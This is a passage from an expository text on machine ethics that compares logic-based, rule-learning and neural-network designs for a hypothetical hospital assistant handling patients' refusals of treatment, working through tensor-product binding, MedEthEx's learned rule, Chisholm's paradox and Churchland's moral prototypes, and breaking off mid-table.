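Gareth Evans reached a similar principle in 1982 from a different starting point, by asking what it takes to credit someone with a thought at all. Clapp and Duhau quote and analyze his statement of it in *Varieties of the generality constraint*. Roughly, someone who can think that the nurse is careless must also be able to think that the nurse is kind, tired, or anything else the thinker has a conception of. The thinker must also be able to think that the doctor is careless, and likewise for other people they can think about.

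The assistant in the earlier example records a refusal by changing one bit in a field reserved for this patient and this drug. If it cannot represent that the patient's sister refused, or that the patient agreed, then by Evans's standard it does not think that the patient refused, even though the bit is reliable and controls what the assistant does. This standard is demanding for a machine ethicist, but it concerns what the system can represent and sets no requirement on format.

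To get from the constraint to inner sentences takes two more steps:

1. A thinker who can have the thought that the nurse is careless can have the related thoughts too.
2. This is because the thought draws on two separable abilities, one for thinking about the nurse and one for thinking about carelessness.
3. Separable abilities require separable symbols.

Evans accepted the second step but not the third, since he held that concepts are abilities and not symbols. A person's abilities can be separable in what she can do even if she has no separate object inside her for each one. For example, a pianist's ability to play louder is separable from her ability to play faster.

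The generality constraint can be stated in stronger or weaker forms. Clapp and Duhau ask under what conditions a thinker must be able to have the related thoughts, what having a thought involves (grasping what would make it true, or something less), and how many substitutions the thinker must manage. Ordinary people can't meet the constraint if all three answers are strict, and it becomes nearly trivial if all three are lax. Evans himself called it "an ideal, to which our actual system of thoughts only approximately conforms". *The generality of particular thought* raises objections to the arguments for a strong version and defends a weaker one.

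Evans also exempted combinations that make no sense, such as the thought that Caesar is a prime number. In ethics this exemption needs care. Excluding "The antibiotic wronged the nurse" seems harmless, but it is contested whether a guard dog can wrong a visitor, or a visitor the dog. A designer who allows only adult humans as X and Y in "X wronged Y" has answered that moral question, even though the restriction looks like a rule of grammar.

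### Six marks of a language of thought

The hypothesis that people think in a sentence-like format has changed since 1988. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2023), in *The Best Game in Town*, no longer equate it with the claim that mental representations have structure, because maps and images have structure too. They list six marks:

- **Discrete constituents.** A system can delete "tired" from "the tired nurse refused" and leave the rest intact. In a picture of a pink square, the part that shows the colour is also the part that shows the shape.
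- **Role-filler independence.** The symbol for the nurse is the same whether she harms or suffers harm, and the role of agent is the same whoever fills it.
- **Predicate–argument structure.** The format applies a predicate to an argument to give something true or false, as in REFUSED(patient).
- **Logical operators.** There are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if", and "not" is the same symbol whatever it negates.
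- **Inferential promiscuity.** The representations are available for inference automatically, without help from a natural language such as English.
- **Abstract conceptual content.** A symbol can stand for harm in general and leave out whether the harm is a bruise or a broken promise.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues say that many of these marks, perhaps all, are not necessary. A format can be more or less language-like, and they predict only that the marks tend to occur together. They leave open whether every language of thought is fully systematic. A moral machine may therefore need some marks of a language of thought but not others. Representing the claims in the table most obviously requires role-filler independence and something that functions like logical operators, including "every" and "some".

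Some of their evidence bears directly on operators. They describe an experiment by Piantadosi and colleagues in which people learned invented words from examples. "Wudsy", for instance, might apply to the tallest object that is either blue or green. When the experimenters compared computer models with the human learners, models that relied only on basic features or on similarity to remembered examples matched the human learners poorly. Models with a full set of logical connectives did much better, and adding "every" and "some" improved them again. Phrases such as "unless he consents" and "everyone affected" have this kind of logical form, and researchers have applied related models to the learning of moral rules.

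This evidence is about how people learn, though, and a machine could make the same distinctions in another way. It is disputed even for people. A published commentary, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, calls the overall case "rather weak". Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that neural networks might match such results, and they name transformers, the design behind today's language models, as a candidate.

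### Smolensky's tensor products

Paul Smolensky took up the challenge from the connectionist side. Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a way to represent who fills which role using only lists of numbers (vectors), with no stored sentence. A small example needs two fillers and two roles:

nurse = (1, 0), visitor = (0, 1)

agent = (1, 0), patient = (0, 1)

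The crudest approach adds the fillers' vectors. If the nurse is (1, 0) and the visitor is (0, 1), "nurse harmed visitor" and "visitor harmed nurse" both become (1, 1), so no later process can recover who harmed whom from the sum.

Smolensky instead *binds* each filler to its role before adding. The *tensor product*, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. Here that gives four products, which fit into a square with a row for each number in the filler and a column for each number in the role. For "nurse harmed visitor":

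```
nurse ⊗ agent     visitor ⊗ patient     sum
   [1 0]               [0 0]            [1 0]
   [0 0]        +      [0 1]        =   [0 1]
```

For "visitor harmed nurse":

```
visitor ⊗ agent   nurse ⊗ patient       sum
   [0 0]               [0 1]            [0 1]
   [1 0]        +      [0 0]        =   [1 0]
```

The network identifies who did the harm by multiplying each matrix by the agent vector, which here picks out the first column. The first matrix gives (1, 0), the nurse, and the second gives (0, 1), the visitor. The example leaves out the verb, but longer vectors would allow a third role for the act.

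With such simple vectors each cell stands for one person in one role, and the scheme looks suspiciously like the feature sets that Fodor and Pylyshyn rejected. The difference appears when every number takes part in representing everything. Let nurse = (0.8, 0.6), visitor = (0.6, −0.8), agent = (0.6, 0.8) and patient = (0.8, −0.6). "Nurse harmed visitor" is then

```
[ 0.96  0.28]
[-0.28  0.96]
```

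Multiplying this matrix by the agent vector gives exactly the nurse's vector, (0.8, 0.6), although no cell, row or column of the matrix represents the nurse.

Smolensky also lets a bound structure fill a role in a larger one. The matrix for "the nurse harmed the visitor" can fill the role of first event and the matrix for "the porter helped the doctor" the role of second event, so the two no longer mix. However, each level of embedding multiplies the number of units needed, and a network of a given size can hold only so much without error. Two-number vectors, for example, allow only two independent roles, so a third, such as bystander, would overlap with the others and make the answers less accurate.

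### Possible or guaranteed

In their reply to Smolensky, *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, Fodor and McLaughlin (1991) object to his scheme partly because of what the matrix contains. As Aydede explains in *Language of Thought*, they count one expression as a Classical constituent of another only if the first is present whenever the second is. The vector for the nurse is not present in the matrix containing 0.96 and appears only after a further multiplication. They argue that something that isn't present can't cause anything, so the network's processes cannot respond to the parts of its representations.

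The arithmetic suggests otherwise. Go back to the simple vectors and multiply either sentence matrix, on the right, by

```
[0 1]
[1 0]
```

This exchanges the columns, so "nurse harmed visitor" becomes "visitor harmed nurse". The network never extracts the nurse or the visitor, and the same operation works for any other two people. A similar operation could help an assistant check whether a judgement would still hold if the parties changed places. Aydede also discusses a network that David Chalmers trained to perform structure-sensitive operations without explicit parts. Aydede thinks serious technical difficulties remain and that nobody has shown whether such processing can do everything the Classical account requires.

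Quilty-Dunn and colleagues similarly object that tensor products fail to preserve the identity of the original elements and so give up role-filler independence. This seems right about what is stored. But if the roles are independent, the network can retrieve exactly the same nurse vector from either role. That is enough unless the parts must also survive in storage, which the moral examples do not seem to require.

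Fodor and McLaughlin's other objection is that such a network can be systematic but does not have to be. Under connectionism, Smolensky could equally have built a network that can bind the nurse to the agent role but never to the patient role. If human thought is systematic as a matter of psychological law, a theory that merely permits systematic networks does not explain that law.

Classical systems can also have gaps in what they can represent. A programmer can write a grammar in which "the nurse" may occur only before the verb, and the resulting system will store sentences with proper parts but be unable to represent harm to nurses. To rule this out, the Classicist must add that the grammar treats all names alike. The connectionist can likewise add that the network binds every filler to every role, and it is hard to see why only one side should be allowed its extra assumption. Hadley argues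 along these lines that some networks are systematic by law in the same sense as Classical systems.

A hospital needs grounds for expecting the assistant to handle untested combinations of people and roles, which is a narrower requirement than an explanation of human psychology. A grammar that treats all names alike provides those grounds. So does a hand-built tensor network, because its multiplication does not depend on who the people are. A network that learns its own way of representing roles, as language models do, provides no such assurance.

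Fluent answers about who harmed whom are weak evidence that a model has sentence-like representations, since it may have met similar sentences many times in training. With ten people and five harmful acts, there are 10 × 9 × 5 = 450 claims of the form "X did this to Y". A system that had memorised 400 of them would look competent until it was tested on the other 50. A better test keeps some combinations out of training. For example, the training data could include an invented person only as someone who acts on others, and the test could then ask about events in which others act on her.

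Researchers can also change the internal states directly. They might find the pattern of activity that seems to mark the agent, swap it with the one that marks the patient, and see whether the model then names the other person when asked "Who owes an apology?" If the swap also worked for people and acts not used to find the patterns, it would be good evidence that the model represents roles separately from who fills them, but it would not show that the model stores anything like a sentence.

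### How much of this concerns format

Passing both tests may not show that a trained network has a language of thought. *Systematicity redux* states the dilemma that Fodor and Pylyshyn left for connectionists. A network that cannot explain systematicity is inadequate as a theory of the mind, and one that explains it by implementing a language of thought is no alternative to the language of thought hypothesis. In *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, Guarini uses Smolensky's model to argue that networks can avoid this dilemma by explaining systematicity without implementing a Classical architecture.

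Aydede thinks this way of avoiding a language of thought is less radical than it sounds. On his reading, a system has a language of thought if its representations have a combinatorial syntax and semantics and its operations are sensitive to that structure. Whether the parts sit side by side in memory, as words do on a page, is a detail of implementation. A tensor network that met both conditions would therefore be a new sort of language of thought. This broad usage makes the hypothesis easier to accept but much less useful to an engineer deciding what to build.

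Chalmers, in *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, offers a more useful division. The representational hypothesis is roughly that thought involves structured representations, and the computational one is roughly that thinking is computation over symbols. He accepts the first and opposes the second. The moral examples support a version of the first for machines. To reason well about harm and consent, an assistant needs states in which the agent, the act and the person acted on can vary separately. It also needs some way to handle "not", "unless" and "everyone", and its later processing has to respond to all these differences.

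They give little support to the second. Even logical operators don't require stored sentences, as the eight-bit version of Gibbard's theory showed. None of its strings was part of another, yet its "and" worked for any contents within the worlds and norms its designer had listed.

Moral principles may still be worth storing as sentences. A ward manager can read "Do not press a patient who has understood and refused" and object to it, but she cannot understand a matrix containing 0.96 and −0.28 until someone decodes it. This gives people a reason to prefer sentences even if the machine would reason equally well without them.

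## Moral principles written as rules and logic

If people can read an assistant's principles, they can check whether its actions follow from them. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, propose that a robot should do this checking itself, performing an action only if it can prove that the action is permissible under an ethical code that people have chosen.

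### Acting only on a proof

The robot's premises include the rules of the ethical code, general truths about such things as time and action, and facts about its surroundings, such as the hospital's floor plan. A program called a theorem prover then looks for a chain of logical steps from these premises to a verdict. For the hospital assistant, a very short chain might be:

1. Nobody may press a patient who understands his treatment and has refused it. (From the code.)
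2. This patient understands his treatment. (From the record.)
3. He has refused it. (From the record.)
4. So the assistant may not press him.

If the record does not show whether he understands, the prover cannot derive line 4, and it may also be unable to prove that pressing him is permissible. The robot then suspends its action and consults a person. This design can therefore distinguish between failing to settle whether pressing him is acceptable and concluding that it is, which a single disapproval score could not do.

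The proofs use *deontic logic*, which extends ordinary logic with symbols for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. The standard version can express that something ought to be the case, but not who ought to bring it about. This is a problem on a ward, where "someone ought to tell the patient" may leave the nurse and the assistant each waiting for the other. Bringsjord and colleagues therefore use a logic that John Horty developed, which can express that a particular agent ought to see to something.

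Their worked example takes place in an intensive care unit in 2020, then well in the future. One robot looks after a patient on life support who should recover, and could switch off the machine to obtain organs for five other people. A second robot looks after a patient in extreme pain, and could delay an expensive painkiller to save money. There are four candidate codes. One requires both acts and another forbids both, while each of the remaining two gives an instruction to only one of the robots. For each code, the prover tries to derive the best outcome, in which both patients get their care. It succeeds only with the code that forbids both acts:

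1. Suppose that this code is in force.
2. Then the first robot ought to keep the life support on, and the second ought not to delay the painkiller.
3. The robots do what they are strictly obliged to do.
4. So the life support stays on and the painkiller arrives on time.

Line 3 is an assumption, and it is the only link between what the robots ought to do and what they do. The logic cannot make it true, so an engineer has to build robots that do what they conclude they ought to do.

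Anyone can check each step of a proof, given its premises. For this reason, Bringsjord and colleagues recommend natural deduction, a style of proof whose steps resemble ordinary argument, such as supposing the opposite of a claim and deriving a contradiction. They contrast proof with testing, because a proof covers every situation in which its premises are true, while a robot that has behaved well in a thousand trials may still misbehave in the next one.

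A proof does not check its premises. If a nurse wrongly records that a confused patient understands his treatment, the assistant can validly prove that it must leave him alone. A bad code also supports valid proofs. The harshest code in the example implies that the first robot ought to end its patient's life. Bringsjord and colleagues accept this, since they do not favor any ethical theory and leave the choice of code to human overseers.

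Refusing to act without a proof can also do harm. A prover can run out of time before finding a proof that exists, and a human may not answer at three in the morning. If the patient's infection is spreading, doing nothing until someone replies is itself a choice. Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, make the same point against barring machines from acting wherever there is no moral consensus.

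### Learning a rule from scored cases

This method needs somebody to write the code. People often agree about particular cases without being able to state a rule that fits them. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) tried to get a machine to find the rule. The result was MedEthEx, the adviser on refusals of treatment.

The team had first built a simpler program, JEREMY, named after the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham. For each person affected by an action, a user estimates how much pleasure or displeasure it would bring, from −2 to +2, and how likely that effect is (0.8, 0.5 or 0.2). JEREMY multiplies the two numbers for each person, adds up the results and recommends the action with the highest total. Suppose that pressing the patient would very likely annoy him somewhat and might greatly relieve his daughter, for a total of (−1 × 0.8) + (2 × 0.5) = 0.2, while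 accepting his refusal would very likely please him somewhat and might greatly upset her, for a total of (1 × 0.8) + (−2 × 0.5) = −0.2. JEREMY would recommend pressing him because of his daughter's feelings, although it is his body. Anderson and colleagues reject the theory behind the program because it lets a gain in total pleasure override an individual's rights.

MedEthEx is based on W. D. Ross's *prima facie* duties, each of which a person should fulfil unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross gave no procedure for deciding which duty is stronger in a given case. MedEthEx uses three duties from medical ethics: avoiding harm (nonmaleficence), doing good (beneficence) and respecting autonomy. An ethicist scores each action on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. When a patient refuses treatment, pressing him again always scores −1 on autonomy,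 while accepting his refusal scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not.

The program learned from four cases. In case 1, a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a probably fatal infection, because long-standing religious beliefs forbid him to take medicine. The patient in case 2 has heard untrue rumours that a drug is unsafe, but the drug would only ease some symptoms of a virus. In case 3, a man with incurable cancer refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more months, having convinced himself that he does not have cancer. In case 4, a man refuses safe surgery to remove a disfiguring growth, and his doctor thinks that depression explains the refusal. The scores below are in the order harm, benefit, autonomy:

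| Case | Press again | Accept | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept |
| 2. Symptom relief | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept |
| 3. Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Press again |
| 4. Surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Press again |

MedEthEx compares two actions by subtracting one action's scores from the other's. In case 1, subtracting the scores for pressing from those for accepting gives (−4, −4, 3), so harm and benefit count heavily for pressing, and autonomy counts for accepting.

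A simple way to decide would be to give each duty a fixed weight and add up the weighted scores. Anderson and colleagues say that such weights cannot express how the duties are related, and their own scores support this. Let *h*, *b* and *a* be the weights of harm, benefit and autonomy. Case 1 is decided correctly only if 3*a* > 4*h* + 4*b*, so *a* must be greater than 4/3 (*h* + *b*). Case 3 is decided correctly only if 2*h* + 2*b* > 2*a*, so *a* must be less than *h* + *b*. No non-negative weights satisfy both conditions. The result depends on the scale, however, because a score much higher than +2 for accepting a fully autonomous refusal would remove the conflict.

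The team used *inductive logic programming*, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules. The rules must cover every example of one action being better than another and none of the counterexamples. The counterexamples here are the same four cases with the two actions swapped. The program learned this rule, in which one action is better than another if the differences satisfy at least one row:

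| Row | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | any | any | at least 3 |
| B | at least −1 | at least −3 | at least −1 |
| C | at least 1 | any | at least −2 |
| D | any | at least 3 | at least −2 |

The program learned row B, for example, from case 2, in which accepting is preferable to pressing and the differences are (0, −2, 2). The row's limits are much looser than those numbers because the program relaxed each one as far as it could without admitting a counterexample. The harm limit of −1 excludes (−2, −2, 2), which is case 3 swapped. The benefit limit excludes (0, −4, 2), which is case 4 swapped, and the autonomy limit excludes (0, 2, −2), which is case 2 swapped. If a later case shows that a row is too permissive, the program tightens it.

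For the religious patient, accepting gives (−4, −4, 3) and satisfies row A, while pressing gives (4, 4, −3) and satisfies no row. If he instead refuses the same antibiotic because of a false rumour, accepting scores only +1 on autonomy, so pressing gives (4, 4, −2). This satisfies rows C and D, and the system recommends trying again. In English, the rule is to challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would involve any harm or the loss of a large benefit.

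The dilemma allows three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy, which makes 18 cases. The rule recommends accepting the refusal in all nine cases where it is fully autonomous and in two others, and pressing in the other seven. Four examples were enough to cover the remaining cases, which Anderson and colleagues say supports their approach. The demonstration is neat but small. The right answers came from a standard book on medical decisions and the team's own ethicist, so the rule succeeds by agreeing with them.

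The rule is a stored sentence with reusable parts. Either action can go in either position, which is how the team obtained its counterexamples. But the rule contains nothing about rumours, religion or antibiotics, because the scoring removes these details before the rule applies. Case 2 suggests that some of the removed detail matters morally. A nurse could tell the patient that the rumour is false without pressing him to take the drug, and most people would probably want her to. MedEthEx cannot recommend this because its only options are "accept" and "try again".

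### What to do after breaking a duty

Rules for a hospital also have to cover what happens after someone breaks one. Roderick Chisholm showed in 1963 that this is surprisingly hard to express in standard deontic logic. Bringsjord and colleagues, who list the problem among the threats to their own method, give a hospital version about a surgeon called Jones:

1. Jones ought to perform a lifesaving operation.
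2. It ought to be that, if he performs it, he tells the patient he is going to.
3. If he does not perform it, he ought not to tell the patient he is going to.
4. He does not perform it.

These sentences are plainly consistent, and something like them has probably been true in many hospitals. To put them into symbols, let *s* stand for "Jones performs the operation" and *t* for "Jones tells the patient he is going to". The symbol O means "it ought to be that", ¬ means "not" and → means "if … then". The logic has an axiom that obligations carry over to what they require, O(P → Q) → (OP → OQ), and another that they never conflict, OP → ¬O¬P. The derivation runs:

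```
1.  Os                       sentence 1
2.  O(s → t)                 sentence 2
3.  ¬s → O¬t                 sentence 3
4.  ¬s                       sentence 4
5.  O(s → t) → (Os → Ot)     first axiom
6.  Os → Ot                  from 2 and 5
7.  Ot                       from 1 and 6
8.  O¬t                      from 3 and 4
9.  Ot → ¬O¬t                second axiom
10. ¬O¬t                     from 7 and 9
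```

Lines 8 and 10 contradict each other, which is dangerous for a robot that acts on proofs. In classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so once a colleague had done something wrong, the safeguard would fail and the robot could prove that it is permissible to press the patient or to switch off his life support.

Sentences 2 and 3 look alike in English but have different forms in symbols. Translating them into the same form avoids the contradiction, but loses the meaning of whichever sentence is changed. If sentence 2 becomes *s* → O*t*, it is true merely because Jones does not operate, whatever he ought to say. If sentence 3 becomes O(¬*s* → ¬*t*), it follows from sentence 1 alone, and so does the opposite instruction, O(¬*s* → *t*).

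Attaching dates to the duties seems more promising, but it doesn't work for every example. In the version in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox*, you ought to keep a promise to see a friend on Friday and, if you break it, to apologise on Saturday. The logic could then treat the two days' duties separately. But Jones would have to tell his patient before operating, and other examples don't involve time. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *A Bit More on Chisholm's Paradox*, Paul McNamara discusses a neighbourhood where there ought to be no dogs. If there are no dogs, there ought to be no warning signs, but if there are dogs, there ought to be signs. There are in fact dogs. Dates don't help here because the example involves no actions or sequence of events.

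One repair gives up on building "if he doesn't operate, he ought not to tell" out of an ordinary "if" and an ordinary "ought". It introduces a new symbol, O(*q*/*p*), for a *conditional obligation*: given *p*, it ought to be that *q*. On an early version of this idea, the sentence is true if *q* holds in all the best situations in which *p* holds. Suppose we rank Jones's possibilities from best to worst:

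1. He operates and tells the patient.
2. He operates without telling the patient.
3. He neither operates nor tells the patient he will.
4. He tells the patient he will operate, and doesn't.

In the best situation, he operates, so he ought to operate. In the best situation where he operates, he also tells the patient, so he ought to tell the patient given that he operates. In the best situation where he does not operate, he says nothing, so he ought not to tell the patient given that he does not operate. All four of Chisholm's sentences are now true together without contradiction.

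The drawback is that the system can no longer draw the conclusion it needs. It cannot infer that he ought not to tell from "he does not operate" and "given that he does not operate, he ought not to tell". The best situation overall is still the one in which he operates and tells, so the system still concludes that he ought to tell his patient about an operation that will not happen. McNamara asks what the point of a conditional duty is if one can never apply it.

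A common compromise lets the system apply the conditional duty once its condition is settled, meaning that nobody can still change it. This suits the hospital assistant fairly well. If it is about to press a patient who has understood and refused, nothing is settled yet and its duty is to stop. If it has already pressed him, its duty is to apologise or tell a nurse. But designers then have to represent which facts are settled, and the system must drop duties that nobody can still fulfil, or the old conflict returns.

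Other logicians keep the inference from the facts but reject the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 7. Their view has trouble with cases such as "if the assistant presses him, it ought to press him politely". If the assistant is going to press him, then it ought to press him politely. Pressing someone politely is still pressing him, so by the first axiom the assistant ought to press him merely because it is going to.

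### The argument that morality cannot be codified

Chisholm's puzzle concerns how to write a particular kind of rule. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser raised a more general objection in 2015, in a paper about autonomous weapons. Danaher (2015), in *Should we stop killer robots*, reconstructs it as follows:

1. For an autonomous weapon to exercise moral judgement, moral judgement must be codifiable, meaning that an exhaustive list of principles could capture it.
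2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore autonomous weapons cannot exercise moral judgement.

Nothing in the argument depends on weapons, so it would equally rule out a hospital assistant that judges for itself.

Prominent philosophers have supported the second premise. John McDowell argued in 1979 that however carefully someone draws up a moral code, cases will arise in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". Jonathan Dancy, a *moral particularist*, holds that moral judgement does not rest on general principles and always depends on the details of the case. Suppose a patient's relatives would be glad if he took a prescribed sedative. Their gladness is usually a small reason for him to take it. But if they want him drowsy so that he will sign a new will, their gladness is no reason to take it, and may be a reason not to. JEREMY would add their gladness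 to the total in both cases. We could add an exception for greedy relatives, but particularists expect that we would always need further exceptions.

Some small areas of ethics may still have rules, even if people's moral outlook as a whole can't be reduced to them. In MedEthEx, for example, four short rows reproduce the ethicists' answers to 18 cases. This is a weaker counterexample than it seems, because someone has to decide whether the patient's refusal is fully autonomous before the rule applies. That includes deciding whether his fears are irrational and whether his values are likely to change. The program provides a series of questions about this, but a health worker has to answer them. Some philosophers who believe in moral principles say that people need moral judgement to apply them, and MedEthEx illustrates their point well.

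The argument's first premise is its weak point, and Purves and co-authors hardly defend it. They seem to reason that a computer follows step-by-step instructions, so someone must be able to write the instructions for moral judgement. In one sense every program is a code, but the instructions in a neural network are to multiply numbers, add them and adjust the results, and none of these is a moral principle. Trained networks recognise faces even though nobody can write down rules for recognising a friend's face. McDowell and Dancy deny that anyone could state principles that capture moral judgement, but it does not follow that no computation could produce it.

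Danaher similarly replies that a machine can infer its own principles from large sets of cases. He adds that engineers might one day copy a human brain in software without articulating any principles. A machine that learns explicit rules, as MedEthEx does, still ends up with a code, so a particularist can raise the same objection to it. The reply works better for a network that never forms a list of principles, or for a system that keeps revising what it counts as a reason.

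The argument applies to such systems only if no computer can have whatever makes uncodifiable judgement possible in people. Purves and co-authors defend a claim of this kind, mentioning practical wisdom, consciousness and the ability to adjust principles and judgements about cases until they fit together. They also cite Hubert Dreyfus's view that no list of instructions could reproduce people's tacit knowledge, but his argument has the same gap as the first premise. If consciousness is the obstacle, its absence would rule out moral machines even if morality were codifiable, so the claim about codes adds nothing. Anderson and colleagues say they modelled their method on the adjustment of principles to cases, although in their project people decide when the rule has got a case wrong.

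In response to the charge that they are guessing about future technology, Purves and co-authors say that their claims, if true, hold for every possible machine. This describes their claims fairly, but it does not make the further premise any more probable. Danaher is sceptical about such claims because they tend to turn out false.

He also discusses what would follow if the argument succeeded. If a soldier with sound moral judgement picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the situation, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5% of the time, it is hard to insist on using the soldier. Purves and co-authors answer with a separate argument about acting for the right reasons. That argument applies less to an adviser that only makes recommendations, since the health worker who acts on its advice can supply the reasons.

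Bringsjord and colleagues partly agree with their critics. They grant that their method is useless where nobody can formulate an ethical code, and they strongly recommend that engineers not build robots for life-or-death situations if experts cannot express the governing principles in clear English.

### Joining rules to learning

Researchers in machine ethics have long classified designs as top-down if they start from a theory, bottom-up if they learn from data, and hybrid if they do both. Tolmeijer and colleagues used this division in their survey and found 48 ethical machines described in enough detail to classify. MedEthEx is something of a hybrid, because people supplied the duties and the program learned how to trade them off.

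The systems of 2006 are now technologically outdated. *METHAD*, a later advisory system from the Technical University of Munich, covers a range of hospital dilemmas, whereas MedEthEx handled only one, and it stores what it has learned in a weighted network. Bringsjord and colleagues wrote that machines could not work directly with ordinary language and would not for the foreseeable future, so people would have to translate every principle and fact into logic. Language models now take instructions in English. Developers also use written principles to train them, but a model trained this way does not have to prove anything before it acts.

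An obvious hybrid would use each technique for what it does best. A language model would turn what the patient says into scores or logical facts, and a separate program would apply a rule that the hospital's ethics committee had read and approved. The committee could check the rule without understanding the language model.

But it could not check the translation in the same way, and with a rule like MedEthEx's a single point can matter a great deal. Suppose that a patient with a probably fatal infection refuses the antibiotic and says, "My brother died on these tablets." He may know of an allergy that runs in his family, or he may have a fear unrelated to this drug. If the model treats his refusal as fully autonomous, accepting it scores (−4, −4, 3) relative to pressing him, and under row A the assistant leaves him alone. If the model takes off one point for irrational fear, the figures become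 (−4, −4, 2), no row supports accepting, and the assistant presses him, though the logic is faultless in both cases. A careful designer would have the assistant apply the rule with both scores and call a nurse whenever the results differ.

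## Moral prototypes and know-how in neural networks

An experienced nurse can often tell a considered refusal from a frightened one, though she could not write down how she does it. In *Rules* (2015), the philosopher Paul Churchland thinks that moral knowledge in general is a skill like this, closer to knowing how to play the piano than to knowing that some sentence is true. He thinks the brain stores it in the strengths of the connections between neurons. If he is right, a machine might be morally competent without containing any moral rules.

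### Competence without stated rules

Churchland argues partly from social animals. Chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, yet an adult will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and will return the food to the infant. He also describes a relative, Aunt Betty, who could not produce or understand sentences after a stroke but could still comfort crying children and divide pastries fairly among them.

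These cases make it plausible that much social competence doesn't depend on English or any other public language. They are weaker evidence against a language of thought, since its defenders can say that chimpanzees have one too. A loss of speech and comprehension doesn't establish Churchland's claim that patients like Aunt Betty can no longer form thoughts with a linguistic structure. Aunt Betty had also learned her morals over decades among people who talked about them.

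Churchland also makes an argument about speed. A chess program that looks ahead two moves by each player, with about thirty options at every turn, has to evaluate 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. Looking ahead four moves each brings the total close to a trillion. Brain processes run at no more than about a hundred cycles per second, so people can't play chess this way, and Churchland thinks they can't search a vast store of moral rules this way either. But computers can play chess this way, and one beat the world champion in 1997. The argument therefore applies to how people manage to be moral, and doesn't give designers of artificial agents a reason to avoid rules.

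### Points, regions and prototypes

Churchland explains his alternative with a toy network that recognises emotions in faces. It has 4,096 input cells, each of which registers the brightness of one part of a picture. Every input cell connects to all 80 cells in a middle layer, which makes 327,680 weighted connections. The middle layer then activates one of five output cells, such as the cell for happiness.

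At any moment, the activity of the middle layer is a list of 80 numbers, which we can treat as a point in an 80-dimensional space. Before training, happy faces produce points scattered across this space. Training adjusts the connections until happy faces produce points close together and far from those for angry faces. The typical case at the centre of such a cluster is a *prototype*, and the network classifies a new face by the prototype it most resembles.

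Churchland thinks people classify moral situations the way trained neural networks classify their inputs. He conjectures a space in which one large region contains the morally significant acts, with smaller regions inside it for bad acts and still smaller ones for lying, cheating and stealing. Moral education reshapes this space as a child meets more examples. In his account, a prototype also brings expectations and responses. A child who sees Johnny take a banana from the bag next to Michael sees a theft, expects a quarrel and tells Johnny off, all within a second. If Johnny was taking back a banana that Michael had stolen from him, the child has applied the wrong prototype, and may realise this only when the others don't react as expected.

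The idea of a prototype comes from psychology, where Eleanor Rosch found in the 1970s that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A robin, for instance, is a better example of a bird than a penguin. Peter Gärdenfors later developed a theory of *conceptual spaces*, in which the dimensions stand for qualities such as size or hue and a concept is a region of the space. If every case belongs to its nearest prototype, the regions are convex, which means that anything between two members of a concept is also a member. Convexity is a substantial assumption in ethics. It may be acceptable to tell a patient everything about a drug's side effects, or nothing if he has asked not to know, while telling him half could mislead him. A system could handle this by having two prototypes of acceptable disclosure, but a designer or a learning algorithm would first have to find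 that it needs two.

Treating moral knowledge as know-how doesn't settle whether moral judgements are beliefs. *Natural Ethical Facts* (Casebeer 2001), a dissertation that Churchland supervised, treats moral judgement as skilful action and explains it with neural networks, but it also defends moral realism and cognitivism, the view that moral judgements are beliefs. In the terms used earlier, Casebeer and Churchland's claim is about the format of moral representations. The points in a network's activation space that represent situations must still preserve who did what to whom.

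### Arguing by comparison

Churchland also draws on how people argue about moral questions. In the abortion debate, one side cites an innocent person's right to live and the other a woman's right to control her own reproduction. Citing these rules rarely settles the dispute, which Churchland thinks is really about whether an early fetus is a person. So each side tries to change how the other sees the fetus, by stressing its likeness to a defenceless human being or to a "mindless clutch of cells".

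Churchland seems right that people often argue by comparison. But whether a fetus counts as a person matters so much only because both sides accept something like a rule against killing innocent people, and some arguments about abortion don't depend on that classification. In 1971, Judith Jarvis Thomson granted for the sake of argument that a fetus is a person, and asked her readers to imagine waking up connected to a famous violinist who will die unless he can use their kidneys for nine months. If they may disconnect themselves, a right to life does not automatically include a right to use someone else's body. Thomson's argument is a comparison, which supports Churchland's view of the method. But it is about what a right includes, and it is hard to see how anyone could raise that question without language.

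### A borderline case on the ward

Suppose the hospital assistant plots every possible response to a refusal on two axes, each running from 0 to 1. The horizontal axis measures how much the response pressures the patient, and the vertical axis measures how much it respects his refusal. The permissible prototype, at (0.2, 0.8), is to mention the drug once and accept his answer. The impermissible prototype, at (0.9, 0.1), is to repeat the warnings and ignore what he says. In a new response, at (0.6, 0.5), the assistant tells him that the decision is his, but that his daughter is very worried and his doctor will be disappointed.

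The distances from the new response to the two prototypes are

to the permissible prototype: √((0.6 − 0.2)² + (0.5 − 0.8)²) = √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5

to the impermissible prototype: √((0.6 − 0.9)² + (0.5 − 0.1)²) = √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5

This is a tie, so the assistant has no verdict. To break it, a designer can multiply the squared difference on each axis by a weight, *p* for pressure and *r* for respect. The squared distances become 0.16*p* + 0.09*r* to the permissible prototype and 0.09*p* + 0.16*r* to the impermissible one, and the larger weight decides the case:

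| Weights | Distance to permissible | Distance to impermissible | Verdict |
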